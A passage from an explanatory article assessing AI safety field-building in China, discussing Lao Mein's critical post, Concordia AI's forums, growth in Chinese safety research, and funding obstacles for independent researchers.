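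Several commenters objected to the post. One said it contained almost no evidence and asked for links. Another thought it unfair to accuse field-builders of merely hoping for a field, since effective altruism had been much less mainstream in the United States five years earlier too. This commenter had recently given a Chinese magazine an interview about AI safety. The interview drew over 100,000 views on WeChat and led a few people to get in touch. A third described a team of about ten people who had worked on field-building for a few years with too little money and too few skilled staff. But someone who had taken a master's in data science at Tsinghua in 2020 couldn't remember any mention of AI safety there.

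Lao Mein's account is one person's impression, drawn from a narrow set of places. When a reader asked for links to the forums, Lao Mein said they were invitation-only and mostly for expatriates, and that it would be worth looking harder for discussions among Chinese people. The post also appeared about six weeks before the BAAI forum, so it can't reflect the large public events that make up most of Concordia's known work.

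The complaint about translation is less convincing now. In January 2026 the Chinese account AI Era published an earnest summary of an essay on AI risk by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, one day after the essay appeared. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) cites this as an example of how well Chinese technology media have received such writing. Imported ideas can evidently find Chinese readers, but this is also awkward for Concordia, because the ideas can now reach those readers without its help.

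Lao Mein also predicted that the field would look the same in five more years if it stayed on its existing path. Three years later, Chinese researchers were producing more than 50 frontier safety papers in a month. That is enough work to count as a field, even if many of those researchers had only moved from neighbouring subjects. Lao Mein's point about jobs holds up better, because research grew mainly at institutions that already funded it. Of the 28 key groups in Concordia's 2026 report, 20 are at universities, which already employ professors and support doctoral students. The number of company laboratories on the list also rose from two to five during 2024.

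That fact also supports the best case for Concordia's approach. Hiring ten researchers at the $50,000 to $100,000 a year Lao Mein had in mind would cost $500,000 to $1 million annually. A professor who moves a laboratory into alignment brings several researchers whom somebody else already pays. If a forum with Huang, Yao and Hinton persuaded even two or three professors to do so, it would probably have been a better use of money than hiring a small team. Because the speakers were well-known scientists, it would also have avoided Lao Mein's other worry, that Chinese audiences would associate AI safety with effective altruism. The argument is plausible, but it depends on professors having changed direction because of a forum, and nobody has identified one who did.

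Talks help people outside these institutions much less. Lao Mein knew of one group in China doing technical alignment work, CSAGI, which its founder was funding personally. Someone from the group replied that it was using mathematical logic to study "ontological crisis", the problem of what an AI system's goals should mean after its understanding of the world changes. They said lack of money was slowing the work.

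Funding for such groups still looked scarce in 2026. In an October essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino described independent safety researchers as having "basically no money", EconoTimes reported. There is no figure for what they receive. Chinese charities took in an estimated 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but the statistics don't separate out AI safety. Foreign donors face legal obstacles. A foreign nonprofit must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must go through the partner's bank account.

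Corvino argues that these conditions favour established institutions, while commercial safety organisations have to find paying customers. Concordia has taken consulting fees and could support itself that way. A theorist persuaded by a lecture to work on ontological crisis would have no obvious customers, and would still need a job at a university, a company or a state laboratory.
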